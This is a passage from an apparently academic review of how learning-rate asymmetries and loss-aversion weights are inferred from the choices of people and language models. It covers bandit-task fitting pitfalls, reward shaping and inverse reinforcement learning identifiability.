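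In the loss pair, both options are worse than the agent expects. Whichever one it plays, its estimate of that option's value falls, which makes the other more attractive. The agent has to play the poorer option repeatedly to learn how bad it is. Once it starts to avoid that option, the estimate stops falling, often well short of −0.8. The gap between the two estimates stays too small, so the agent keeps making mistakes.

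The table shows the size of the effect for an agent with a learning rate of 0.25 and a β of 5. It assumes that the agent already values the better option correctly and that each play of the poorer option returns its average payoff.

| Plays of the poorer option | Gap, win pair | Chooses the better option | Gap, loss pair | Chooses the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 98% | −0.20 | 27% |
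| 2 | 0.71 | 97% | 0.15 | 68% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 96% | 0.41 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 96% | 0.55 | 94% |
| Very many | 0.60 | 95% | 0.60 | 95% |

People show this pattern too. In 2020, Lin and colleagues combined data from several experiments that used the task and found that participants learned the win pairs better than the loss pairs. The difference appeared with both money and points, and persisted when participants knew the probabilities in advance. When fitted to 191 of these participants, a learner with one learning rate and a starting value of 0 produces a very similar difference in simulation. Setting its α and β to the values that earn the most reward shrinks the difference but doesn't remove it. This learner can't account for the few participants who learned the loss pairs better.

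This explanation doesn't require the agent to treat losses differently from gains. Adding 1 to every outcome and to the starting value turns the loss pair into the win pair, but with a starting value of 1 instead of 0. The agent does worse with losses because its starting value of 0 is the best outcome in the loss pair and the worst in the win pair. If it started halfway between the two outcomes in each pair, it would learn both equally well.

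A researcher who compared accuracy on the two pairs could easily conclude that this agent learns more from gains. Fitting two learning rates with the starting value fixed at the midpoint would also mislead, because it would inflate α+ in the win pair and α− in the loss pair. A simple test is to show the agent the outcomes of both options. It then updates both values on every trial, so the starting value cancels out of the difference between them, and an even-handed learner does equally well with wins and losses.

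### Memory and habit

People can often do well in a learning task just by remembering what worked last time. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants in total to see how much evidence of value learning remains in people's choices once a model includes this kind of memory.

Participants saw one picture at a time and had to discover which of three keys was correct for it. A correct answer scored 1 and an error 0. Each block contained two to six pictures. With more pictures, participants could rely less on working memory, which holds only a small amount of information at once.

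Because each picture had two wrong keys, Collins could examine which mistakes people made. An agent that lowers a key's value after an error should favour the wrong key it has tried less often. Participants did this when a block had few pictures, but with six pictures the effect disappeared in four of the five datasets that had blocks of that size. In two datasets, participants who made errors late in large blocks tended to repeat their earlier ones.

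Her models combine two processes:

P(key) = w·P(key from memory) + (1 − w)·P(key from the slow process)

The memory process stores a correct answer immediately but loses it over the following trials. Its weight w falls when the number of pictures exceeds the participant's capacity. For the slow process, Collins compared ordinary value learning with a habit, which works much like the hybrid model's choice trace but is specific to each picture.

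Pressing a key moves its habit strength a fraction α of the way towards 1, whether or not the key was correct. If a key's learned value and habit strength both start at 1/3 and α is 0.1, pressing it in error lowers its learned value to 0.30 but raises its habit strength to 0.40.

The best models with value learning had an α− of 0 in the slow process, so errors had no effect on it. Even these models predicted that people would keep avoiding past errors with six pictures, because memory still contributed to their choices. Matching the observed pattern required something to counteract this avoidance. The model with a habit reproduced the pattern and had the best average fit in all six datasets with reliable feedback. A similar model was also best in the seventh, where feedback was sometimes wrong.

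An agent may register an error, and avoid repeating it for as long as it remembers, yet still have a fitted α− near zero. After a success, memory and habit both make the agent more likely to repeat its choice. After an error, memory makes it more likely to switch while habit makes it more likely to repeat, so the two effects partly cancel out. A model with only learned values and two learning rates has to represent this as a low α−. The near-zero α− that Xia and colleagues found in the butterfly task could have arisen this way, since their models included forgetting but no separate memory or habit.

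However, Collins's results don't show that people treat successes and errors equally. Her best model for the six datasets allows errors to produce smaller updates than successes in both processes. Errors also usually earned 0 points rather than losing any. In the one dataset with losses, 30 people played some blocks for +1 or 0 and others for 0 or −1. Collins found no difference in behaviour between the two kinds of block, which is some evidence against a special role for losses in this task.

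The same analysis would be difficult in an ordinary bandit task. In Collins's simulations with two options, the habit alone performed at chance. When it shared control with a memory of each option's last outcome, that memory led the agent to the better option more often. The habit then strengthened that choice and ended up with preferences much like those of a value learner. With only one wrong option, an observer also can't check which mistakes the agent avoids.

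Collins does not rule out value learning altogether. A model that combined memory, habit and value learning fitted worse than her preferred model but reproduced the error pattern. She also notes that when people are tested long after learning, when working memory can't help, their choices are consistent with standard value learning.

Her paper has apparently not yet drawn a published reply, but other researchers still include value learning in models of the same task. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* separates value learning from memory by assuming that only memory gets worse with more pictures or longer delays. This test separates memory from a slower process well, but it can't distinguish value learning from habit, which would also be unaffected. In *Model-Based Electroencephalography Phenotyping Uncovers Distinct Neurocomputational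 Mechanisms Underlying Learning Impairments Across Psychopathologies*, expectations held in memory enter the prediction errors that drive value learning. If that is right, a well-remembered reward produces little surprise and little value learning, and a model fitted without memory could underestimate the learning rate.

Evidence from a different task also suggests that the usual models lack memory. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, studied 862 people who chose among four options with drifting payoffs of 1 to 100 points. Their best conventional model, which included forgetting and perseveration, predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to. A recurrent neural network, which can carry forward a detailed record of past trials, predicted 68.3%.

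Eckstein and colleagues then kept the structure of the conventional model but let small neural networks learn its update rules. The new value could depend in any way on the old value and the reward, so the model could learn separate rates for positive and negative prediction errors. Accuracy rose only to 60.8%, and the learned rule was close to linear. Adjusting how strongly the model updates after good and bad surprises therefore can't close the gap to the recurrent network. The result doesn't rule out asymmetries in individuals, because the model used the same update rules for everyone.

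### Environments where failure is final

An agent may avoid losses because they bring it closer to a state it can't leave. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, analyses an agent that counts gains and losses at face value and plans ahead perfectly. On each turn, it chooses between a safe change in its wealth and a gamble. If its wealth falls to 0, the process ends, with or without a fixed penalty.

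Chen measures how much more a loss lowers the value of the agent's position than a win raises it. When the gamble is better on average than the safe option, and the safe option is also a gain, this ratio approaches a constant far from the point of failure:

λ̄ = (z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z)

where z is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

D·(p·z + (1 − p)·z^(−r)) = 1

Here p is the probability of winning the gamble and r is the size of a loss divided by the size of a win. D is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one turn later relative to the same reward now. (Chen writes it as β, but it has nothing to do with the inverse temperature.)

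The quantity z describes how the threat of failure fades as an agent grows wealthier. Even a wealthy agent's position is worth slightly less than it would be if failure were impossible. Winning a gamble multiplies this shortfall by z, and losing one multiplies it by z^(−r).

Take p = 0.6, D = 0.95 and equal stakes, so that r = 1. The condition becomes

0.57·z + 0.38/z = 1

which gives z = 0.557. A win removes 44.3% of the shortfall, while a loss adds 79.7% to it. The ratio is 0.797 / 0.443, or about 1.80. This lies between the values that Chen gives for the same discount factor, 1.55 at p = 0.55 and 2.14 at p = 0.65.

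When the agent is far from failure, the shortfall is tiny and the agent takes the gamble with the higher average payoff. A λ̄ of 1.80 therefore does not mean that an observer would see the agent turn down gambles as if losses counted 1.8 times as much as gains. Chen warns against reading the ratio as a psychological loss-aversion weight.

The agent's choices look loss-averse only when failure is near. In one of Chen's examples, the safe option adds 1, while the gamble adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30. The gamble gains 5.1 on average, yet the agent plays safe whenever a single loss would make it fail. An observer who treated each choice as a separate gamble would infer a loss-aversion coefficient λ of at least 1.39.

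In another example, both of the agent's options lose on average. The safe option subtracts 16, and the gamble adds 30 with probability 0.4 or subtracts 50. The gamble is worse on average, but the agent takes it when close to failure because only a win can postpone failure. The same observer would now infer a λ below 0.86, although the agent's reward weights for gains and losses are equal in both examples.

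An agent can look biased in this way without planning perfectly. Chen also trained a simple learning agent with a single learning rate and no knowledge of the odds, and it reproduced the main features of the optimal behaviour. A researcher can test for this cause by offering the same gamble at different distances from failure, or by removing the rule that ends the process, because a fixed reward weight would affect choices in every case. This explanation doesn't apply to a standard bandit task, which runs for a set number of trials whatever the agent wins or loses.

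### Unchosen options, falling rates and noisy updates

Many models leave the value of an unchosen option unchanged when the agent doesn't see its outcome. If that value drifts, the drift can look like an asymmetry. Suppose two options start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.25, and the value of the unchosen option moves 10% of the way towards 0. After a win the chosen option leads by 0.175, and after a loss it trails by 0.075. A two-rate model without drift reproduces these differences with an α+ of 0.35 and an α− of 0.15. If the unchosen value moves 10% of the way towards 0.7 instead, the estimates become 0.21 and 0.29.

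*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports a rule of this kind for people choosing among four options. The latest reward replaces the chosen option's value, while the values of unchosen options drift towards an average of recent rewards. A researcher can look for drift by checking whether an option becomes more or less attractive the longer the agent goes without choosing it.

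Learning rates that fall with experience can also create a false asymmetry. Suppose an agent values an option at the plain average of its outcomes, so its learning rate is 1 for the first outcome, 1/2 for the second, and so on. It starts from 0, wins 1 three times and then gets 0. Its estimate rises to 1 after the first win, stays there for the next two, and then drops to 0.75. The agent weighs all four outcomes equally, and the first win moves the estimate more than the final 0 does only because it came first. Yet constant rates of α+ = 1 and α− = 0.25 reproduce every step.

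If the agent started from 1 and got 0 three times before winning, α− would appear to be the larger rate. Comparing good and bad surprises that occur equally early would reveal the problem. In human data, an apparent tendency to learn more from gains can disappear when the rates are allowed to vary over time, although the model with constant, unequal rates still describes some participants better.

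Noise in the updates is harder to recognise. The softmax rule adds fresh randomness to each choice, but an error in a stored value lasts until later outcomes correct it. Suppose an observer calculates that two options are equally valuable, but noise has put one 0.2 ahead in the agent's memory. With a β of 5, the agent picks that option 73% of the time. If the error persists, the agent makes the same choice twice in a row 61% of the time, compared with the 50% the observer expects. This extra repetition can inflate a two-rate model's estimate of α+, just as a habit can.

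Forced choices can help distinguish noisy updates from real asymmetry. When a researcher decides which option the agent takes, the choice no longer indicates which value the noise has inflated, so the extra repetition should disappear. Chambon and colleagues found an asymmetry only after free choices, so noisy updates could have contributed to it, even in people who learned equally from good and bad outcomes.

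## Can reward weights be read from an agent that has finished learning?

Once an agent has stopped learning, an observer can no longer compare how far its estimates move after wins and after losses, and must rely on its policy alone. When the agent chooses between a simple gamble and a sure amount, its policy can still set limits on the loss-aversion weight λ. In a task with many steps, very different mixtures of gains and losses can lead to the same policy, so the observer needs more information to tell them apart.

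### A single gamble

Suppose an agent can either keep a sure 0 or take a gamble that pays +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. If it counts losses λ times as heavily as gains, the gamble is worth p − λ·(1 − p) to it. The agent should therefore accept whenever

λ < p / (1 − p)

If the agent accepts at p = 0.7, its λ is below 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. If it refuses at p = 0.6, its λ is above 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. An observer can then predict that it will accept at 0.75 and refuse at 0.55, but not what it will do at 0.65. Offering the gamble at 0.65 would narrow the range, because accepting would put λ below 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86 and refusing would put it above.

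These limits depend on several assumptions:

- The agent knows p. An even-handed agent that mistook a 60% chance for a 45% chance would refuse too.
- It always takes the option it values more. With a λ of 1.2 and a β of 3, a softmax agent values the gamble at 0.12 when p is 0.6, yet refuses it 41% of the time. With a noisy agent, the observer has to repeat the offers and find the p at which it accepts half of them.
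- It counts 0 as neither a gain nor a loss.
- Playing has no cost or appeal of its own. An even-handed agent for which playing costs 0.25 also accepts at 0.7 and refuses at 0.6.
- The outcome has no later consequences. An agent close to a state it can't leave may avoid losses even if it weighs them evenly.

Even if all of these hold, payoffs of +1 and −1 aren't enough to distinguish loss aversion from a general tendency to value each further point less. The limits apply to a loss of 1 against a gain of 1, and might not hold for a loss of 100 against a gain of 100.

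An agent that learned the gamble's value by playing it brings in a further unknown, because its old learning rates have left their mark on that value. With outcomes that it registers as 1 and −λ, its long-run average value is zero when

p·α+ = (1 − p)·α−·λ

The observer's limits of 1.5 and 2.33 therefore apply to λ multiplied by α− / α+. An agent with a λ of 2 and equal learning rates makes the same choices as an agent with a λ of 1 that learned twice as fast from losses as from gains. Telling the agent the odds avoids this problem, because the agent doesn't have to learn them.

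### Tasks with many steps

When a task has many steps, an action can be attractive because of its immediate reward or because of the later rewards it leads to. The policy reflects only the combination of the two, so an observer can shift reward from one step to another without changing the best behaviour.

Potential shaping is a systematic way of doing this. It assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

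r′ = r + D·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

As before, D is the discount factor. On any path, the agent gains D times a state's potential when it arrives there and loses the full potential when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted by D once more and cancels the gain. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same for every path from that state.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves the best policies. They also proved that any other change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may alter the best policies unless the observer knows more about the environment. Within one known environment, more changes preserve the best policies. For example, lowering the reward of an action that a perfect maximiser already avoids doesn't change its behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts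 and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, described the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

Shaping can even turn losses into gains. Suppose D is 0.9 and an agent walks along a corridor to a goal, where the task ends. Under one reward function, it loses 1 on every step, including the last. Under another, it gains 9 on the last step and nothing before that. The table gives its discounted total in each case.

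| Steps taken to reach the goal | Loses 1 per step | Gains 9 on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 9.00 |
| 3 | −2.71 | 7.29 |
| 5 | −4.10 | 5.90 |
| Never arrives | −10.00 | 0.00 |

The two totals always differ by 10, so both reward functions give the agent an equally strong incentive to reach the goal quickly. The potential that converts one into the other is −10 for every state before the goal and 0 at the goal. An observer who sees only the agent's movements can't tell whether it is escaping a punishment or pursuing a prize.

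The same problem affects λ when the observer knows the payoffs. Suppose each step costs 1, except the last, which pays 9. From n steps away, the total is −10 + 19·0.9ⁿ⁻¹ for an even-handed agent and −20 + 29·0.9ⁿ⁻¹ for an agent that counts losses double (λ = 2). The constants −10 and −20 don't affect which way the agents walk. If both always take the best action, they behave identically. If they choose by a softmax rule, the agent with λ = 2 behaves like an even-handed agent whose β is 29/19, or about 1.53, times as high.

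### How much a policy leaves open

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy when the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Such an agent follows a softmax rule over long-run values. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026), Kang proves that an agent without this bonus produces the same choice data if its rewards vary randomly, unseen by the observer, and the variations follow a particular distribution.

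Cao and colleagues show that the observer can choose any value v for each state, and that exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and the observed policy π:

r(s, a) = (1/β)·log π(a | s) + v(s) − D·(average v of the next state)

A task with 10 states and 3 actions in each has 30 rewards to infer. The three choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only two independent numbers per state, or 20 in total. The remaining 10 correspond to the values the observer is free to choose.

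If the observer sets every v to 0, each reward is the logarithm of a probability, divided by β. This is never above 0, so the agent appears to face only losses. If the observer instead sets every v to the same large number, each reward rises by a constant, and in a task that never ends they can all become gains, even though the policy is the same in both cases.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), restates the result in terms of reward shaping. Two reward functions produce the same softmax policy exactly when they differ by a potential. The paper fixes β at 1, which sets the scale of the rewards, and treats the discount factor as known.

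Although the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the estimate of λ, a mistake about the discount factor, D, does. Suppose an agent can take a gain of 1 now in return for a loss one step later. The loss at which it is indifferent determines only the product D·λ. If D is really 0.6 and λ is 2, the product is 1.2, and an observer who assumes D is 0.9 will infer that λ is 1.33.

Shaping also explains why starting expectations caused problems for estimates of λ in bandit tasks. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with values raised by the potential, so the two behave indistinguishably under a wide range of choice rules. The two agents from earlier whose outcomes and starting values all differed by 0.5 are a one-step example.

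### What a second environment adds

An observer may not need to know which of the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour is right, as long as the environment stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, for softmax agents, all of these functions give the same difference in value between any two policies. The differences are no longer the same across functions when the effects of actions or the discount factor change.

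Economists often infer rewards to predict the effects of such changes. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences under a very high tax on new cars, then used them to predict how people would respond to lower rates. Past behaviour alone was not enough to predict this, because Denmark had too little experience of other rates.

Changing the environment can also help an observer choose between reward functions. Suppose the last step of the corridor returns the agent to the start instead of ending the task. The agent that loses 1 on every step now has no reason to move forward, because it loses 1 whatever it does. The agent that gains 9 on the last step will keep walking the corridor to collect the 9 again.

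Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an observer sees softmax behaviour in two environments that have the same rewards but differ enough in the effects of actions or in the discount factor, only one reward function fits both, up to a constant added to every reward. The environments differ enough if changes to the values of individual states in one can't be offset by changes to them in the other. With n states and k actions, offsetting changes would have to satisfy n × k equations with only 2n unknowns, which is usually impossible when there are several actions with sufficiently different effects.

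Changing the discount factor helps less if the agent never makes mistakes. If D in the original corridor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a perfect maximiser still walks straight to the goal under either reward function. But a softmax agent's preference for arriving sooner becomes nine times as strong under the reward of 9 as under the penalty, so the observer can tell the two reward functions apart. Cao and colleagues also point out that, in practice, the two environments must not be too similar, because small errors in the estimated policies would then cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

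A single environment can be enough if it has a deadline and the rewards stay the same. On the last step, the agent's choices depend only on the immediate rewards and any known final reward. Comparing these choices with earlier ones can separate immediate from future reward. For this to work, the agent must be able to reach every state, and different sequences of actions must lead it to spend different amounts of time in them.

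### The missing zero

Observing two environments still leaves an unknown constant in the rewards. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, but λ depends on where zero is. In the original corridor, losing 1 on every step before the goal and getting 0 forever after differs only by a constant from getting 0 before the goal and 1 per step forever after. Observing more environments of this kind can't show whether the agent is avoiding losses or seeking gains.

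As in a bandit task, the observer can avoid this problem by including payoffs of −1, 0 and +1 and comparing the differences between the agent's rewards for them. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change those differences.

Another solution is to assume that some action has a known reward. Economic models often set the reward for doing nothing or leaving to 0. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that fixing the reward of one action in every state, or the average reward in every state, leaves only one reward function that fits the behaviour.

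Suppose the agent in the corridor with step costs can quit at any point for a reward of 0. An even-handed agent quits when it is eight or more steps from the goal, and an agent with a λ of 2 quits at five or more. An agent that continues from five steps away but quits from six must have a λ between 1.30 and 1.72. As with the single gamble, these limits are valid only if the agent values quitting at 0. An agent that dislikes giving up will appear less averse to losses than it is.

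If the task can reveal the weights, estimating them from limited data is not unusually hard. The agent's reward can be written as one weight times its gains minus another times its losses, and λ is the ratio of the two weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for weights of this kind the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed runs through the task. Halving the typical error therefore takes about four times as many runs. But their measure counts errors in the weights only to the extent that they affect behaviour, so the result doesn't guarantee that λ can be estimated if changing it has no effect on behaviour.

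### Preferences or mistakes?

All of these methods assume that the agent pursues its reward competently, apart from some randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who can't assume this. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's biases. For any reward function and any policy, some planner turns the first into the second, such as one that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy.

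An agent that accepts the gamble at 70% and refuses it at 60% could therefore be any of the following:

- an agent with a λ of 2 that chooses what is best for it
- an agent with a λ of 1 whose planner mistakenly doubles losses before comparing the options
- an agent that cares about nothing and follows a rule to accept at 65% or above
- an agent whose rewards are the reverse of the first agent's, and whose planner always picks the worst option

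Armstrong and Mindermann list loss aversion among the systematic biases that a planner would have to represent. In other models of choice, it is part of the agent's preferences. The first two agents show that behaviour can't determine whether loss aversion is a bias or a preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the strange ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any planner and reward function that fit the agent can be run to produce its policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few more instructions are enough to turn the policy into an empty explanation, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. The empty explanations are therefore among the simplest available. The two argue that correctly separating the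 agent's preferences from its mistakes should take a more complex explanation. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so a reward function and its opposite are about equally simple.

One weakness of the argument is that program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program. Their argument relies on the claim that no reasonable language would be like this, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition. Still, an observer who chose a language to favour the sensible explanation would already be assuming which explanation is right.

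The problem is also less serious for someone who only wants to predict the agent. An agent with reversed rewards and a reversed planner behaves like the original in every environment, so confusing the two leads to no wrong predictions. Some empty explanations lead to different predictions, which an observer can test. For example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each of its present actions should keep doing the same things when their effects change. Telling preferences from mistakes matters more to someone who wants to give the agent what it wants or correct its errors.

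Researchers can make progress by restricting the planners they consider. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share assumptions that go beyond behaviour. They argue that an observer needs such assumptions and can't derive them from observations.

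Another approach treats apparent biases as sensible responses to the conditions that shaped the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult for humans, partly because human goals differ from what evolution selected for. The approach may be easier to apply to a trained AI system because the developer knows the training environment, but the system may not have adopted the training reward as its goal.

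### When the assumed model is wrong

A good fit can't confirm that the observer chose the right planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that the softmax model can explain any policy that gives every action some chance. If the agent decides in another way, the method still returns a definite reward function, but that function may not be the agent's.

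The size of the error in λ depends on which assumption is wrong. In the single gamble, a mistake about β does not change the inferred λ, because the agent accepts half the time at the same point for every β above 0. A wrong β multiplies the inferred weights on gains and losses by the same factor, and λ is their ratio. A mistake about the agent's beliefs is more serious because it changes λ. If an even-handed agent underestimates its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, it is indifferent when the true chance is 60%, and an observer who assumes the agent knows the odds will infer a λ of 1.5. If the agent underestimates its chance by 20 points, the observer will infer a λ of 2.33.

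More gambles of the same size would make these estimates more precise but not more accurate. To detect the error, an observer has to vary something that affects beliefs and reward weights differently, such as the size of the loss. If the possible loss is only 0.1, an agent with a λ of 1.5 is indifferent at a 13% chance of winning, while an agent that underestimates its chance of winning by 10 percentage points is indifferent at 19%.

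### Predicting an agent in a new setting

An observer who only wants to predict an agent's behaviour in a new setting may not care whether the agent has unusual preferences or makes mistakes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what can be guaranteed about such predictions. They assume that an AI system maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watched it. The observer also sees how much utility each decision produces, on a scale from 0 to 1.

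Even under these favourable assumptions, the agent's next decision can be impossible to predict. In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and the observer wants to know which it will choose for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit everything the observer has seen. In one, the first treatment will help 80% of these patients and the second 20%. In the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. The AI system could have either model, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

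For changes that fix one variable, there is a proof of exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In the simplest case, the observer assumes the worst about one decision and the best about the other. Suppose a change sets every patient's blood pressure to a level that 90% of past patients already had, and that treatment A helped 90% of those patients while treatment B helped 30%. After the change, A helps at least 81% of all patients, even if it helps none of the others, and B helps at most 37%, even if it helps all of them, so the AI system will not choose B. If only 40% of past patients had that blood pressure, A might help as few as 36% and B as many as 72%, and the observer could rule out neither.

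Watching the agent in several environments can tighten these limits. However, Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows that some part of the environment has changed but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. More information about the new setting, such as how common high blood pressure is there, can make the agent more predictable.

The assumption that the observer sees the agent's utility is a serious limitation for inferring reward weights, because an observer usually sees payoffs in points or money and doesn't know how the agent weighs them. Bellot and colleagues also consider the case where the agent's utility is hidden. If the observer knows nothing about how that utility relates to the measured one, the agent's behaviour gives no basis for ruling out any decision in the new setting. In the medical example, they suppose that when the measured outcome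 is good, the agent also counts it as good with a probability of at least 90%. The largest amount by which the agent could rate the first treatment below the second then rises from 0.40 to 0.64, out of a possible 1.

### When the developer knows the weights

AI developers can choose how heavily training weighs good and bad answers, so trained models offer a way to check whether behaviour reveals a known weighting. When every answer is either correct or wrong, though, the ratio of the two weights may leave no trace. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability q, and training gives a weight of w₊ to correct answers and −w₋ to wrong ones. The average score is

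w₊·q − w₋·(1 − q) = (w₊ + w₋)·q − w₋

The last term doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. A simple training method that follows the slope of this average will therefore push q upwards whatever the ratio of the weights, and only their sum affects how strongly it pushes. Weights of 1 and 2 have the same average effect as weights of 2 and 1. The same ambiguity hides λ in a bandit task with two outcomes.

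Actual training departs from this average because it uses limited batches of answers, often rescales the scores and stops after a limited number of updates. This may be why the two weights affected exploration and final performance differently in the EAPO experiments. An observer would need to know a great deal about the training procedure to infer the weights from such effects.

Allowing the model to decline to answer, for a score of 0, would make the ratio visible in principle. Answering is then worthwhile only if

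q > w₋ / (w₊ + w₋)

If correct answers have a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 2, the model should answer when its chance of being right is more than two-thirds. If it answers at 70% and declines at 60%, the weight on wrong answers is between 1.5 and 2.33 times the weight on correct ones, just as in the single gamble. The inference also requires the model to judge its chances accurately and to have learned in training to decline at the right point.

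A developer could use this as a test by training models with different ratios and asking someone who doesn't know the ratios to estimate them from the models' answers. It is unclear whether anyone has recovered unequal training weights from a finished model in this way. In related experiments, Dhoot and colleagues tried to instil a known degree of risk aversion in models and then measured it in their choices. The larger Gemma model overshot the target, so even an observer who measured its behaviour accurately would have inferred the wrong target.

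## What have these fits found in language models, and do the findings hold?

Researchers have variously reported that language models learn more from gains than from losses, react to losses more strongly than people do, and treat gains and losses about equally. These findings come from different models, tasks and fits, and most don't rule out the alternative explanations that have complicated research on people. The best-supported result is that most recent language models give losses only slightly more weight than gains when the prompt describes the gamble in full.

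### An asymmetry in Claude v1.3

Schubert and colleagues reported the earliest of these results. They gave Claude v1.3 the task that Lefebvre and colleagues had used with people, recast as 96 visits to casinos whose machines paid either $0.50 or nothing. They ran the task 50 times and fitted a one-rate and a two-rate model to each run.

The two-rate model received an average probability of 93%. The average α+ was 0.87 and the average α− was 0.10, a much wider gap than the 0.36 and 0.22 that Lefebvre and colleagues found in people. With Claude's rates and a starting value of $0.25, a single win raises a machine's value to about $0.47. The machine then has to lose six times in a row before its value falls below that of an untried one, compared with twice under the human averages.

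Two further experiments, with 24 runs each, used payoffs of +1 and −1. In one, the prompt also reported what the other machine would have paid. Claude's fitted rates showed the usual asymmetry for the chosen machine and the reverse for the unchosen one, and the confirmation-bias model beat a model with four free rates. The other experiment randomly mixed Claude's own choices with visits on which "someone else played" one of the machines. The fit gave an α+ of 0.35 and an α− of 0.08 for Claude's own outcomes, while a single rate was enough for the other player's outcomes.

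All three results match the findings in people, but a habit of repeating choices (perseveration) could also produce them. The preprint does not include a model with perseveration or report parameter recovery.

A learner with the same rate of 0.485 for wins and losses would make exactly the same second choices as a learner with Claude's two rates in the first result, if it also had a habit of repeating its choices. The habit would have to add about four-fifths as much to the log-odds of repeating a choice as a win does. After a win, the effects of habit and learning add up and look like a rate of 0.87. After a loss, they nearly cancel, which looks like a rate of 0.10.

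The second result follows from the same habit, because an agent that tends to repeat its choices and sees the outcomes of both options tends to look as if it has a confirmation bias. The third would follow if only Claude's own choices strengthened the habit. This is plausible because the prompt attributed the other visits to someone else and the researchers divided them equally between the two machines.

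The evidence for equal learning from the other player's wins and losses is also fairly weak. The model with one learning rate for both had an average probability of 77% against the model with two. But BIC penalises the second rate by ln(240), or 5.5 points, because each run contained 240 free choices. If the second rate had never improved the fit, this penalty alone would have given the simpler model an average of about 94%. Separate rates therefore improved the fit in at least some runs.

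Schubert and colleagues found the same three patterns in small networks they trained on bandit tasks. Because such networks come close to the best possible strategy, the team suggests that unequal learning may be rational in these tasks.

The result could equally be a warning about the fit. In the training tasks, each machine's chance of winning was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After w wins in n plays, the ideal estimate of that chance is

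(w + 1) / (n + 2)

This formula gives every win and every loss the same weight. If the networks were close to ideal, they also weighted wins and losses equally, and the gap between α+ and α− must come from something else. It may come from a learning rate that falls with experience. Under the formula, the rate falls from 1/3 for the first outcome to 1/4 for the second and 1/5 for the third.

### Stubborn choices and a capped β

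Later language models strongly tend to repeat their choices. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* reports on DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which chose between two planets that held either gold or nothing. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 choices. In the strictest setting, the models switched planets only 1% to 10% of the time after finding nothing. In that setting, when each planet held gold 25% of the time, the models chose the same planet at least 80 times out of 100 in at least 90% of runs.

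The study fits the basic learning model, with one learning rate, starting values of 0 and an upper limit of 5 on β. The typical learning rate was between 0.09 and 0.22 when both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, and between 0.17 and 0.33 when one gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. In almost every condition, β was practically at its limit.

This fit uses a single learning rate, so it can't reveal an asymmetry. A two-rate fit to the same choices would probably put α− close to 0, because disappointing outcomes so rarely led to a switch. As with Claude, it would be unclear whether that reflected weak learning from bad outcomes or just a tendency to repeat choices.

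The limit on β also makes the learning rates hard to interpret. Suppose an agent picks the same planet on every trial, whatever the outcome. If that planet pays 25% of the time, its learned value hovers around 0.25, while the other planet's value stays at 0. With β at 5, the learning model predicts that the agent will switch about 22% of the time, although it never does. A higher β would correct the prediction, but the limit rules that out, so the fit reduces the error as far as it can by changing the learning rates.

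A high learning rate makes the planet's value drop too far after each failure, and a low one takes too long to raise it from 0. Over 100 trials, the likelihood is highest at a learning rate of about 0.13, or a little over 0.2 for a planet that gives a reward 75% of the time. Both rates fall inside the ranges that the study reports, even though this agent doesn't learn.

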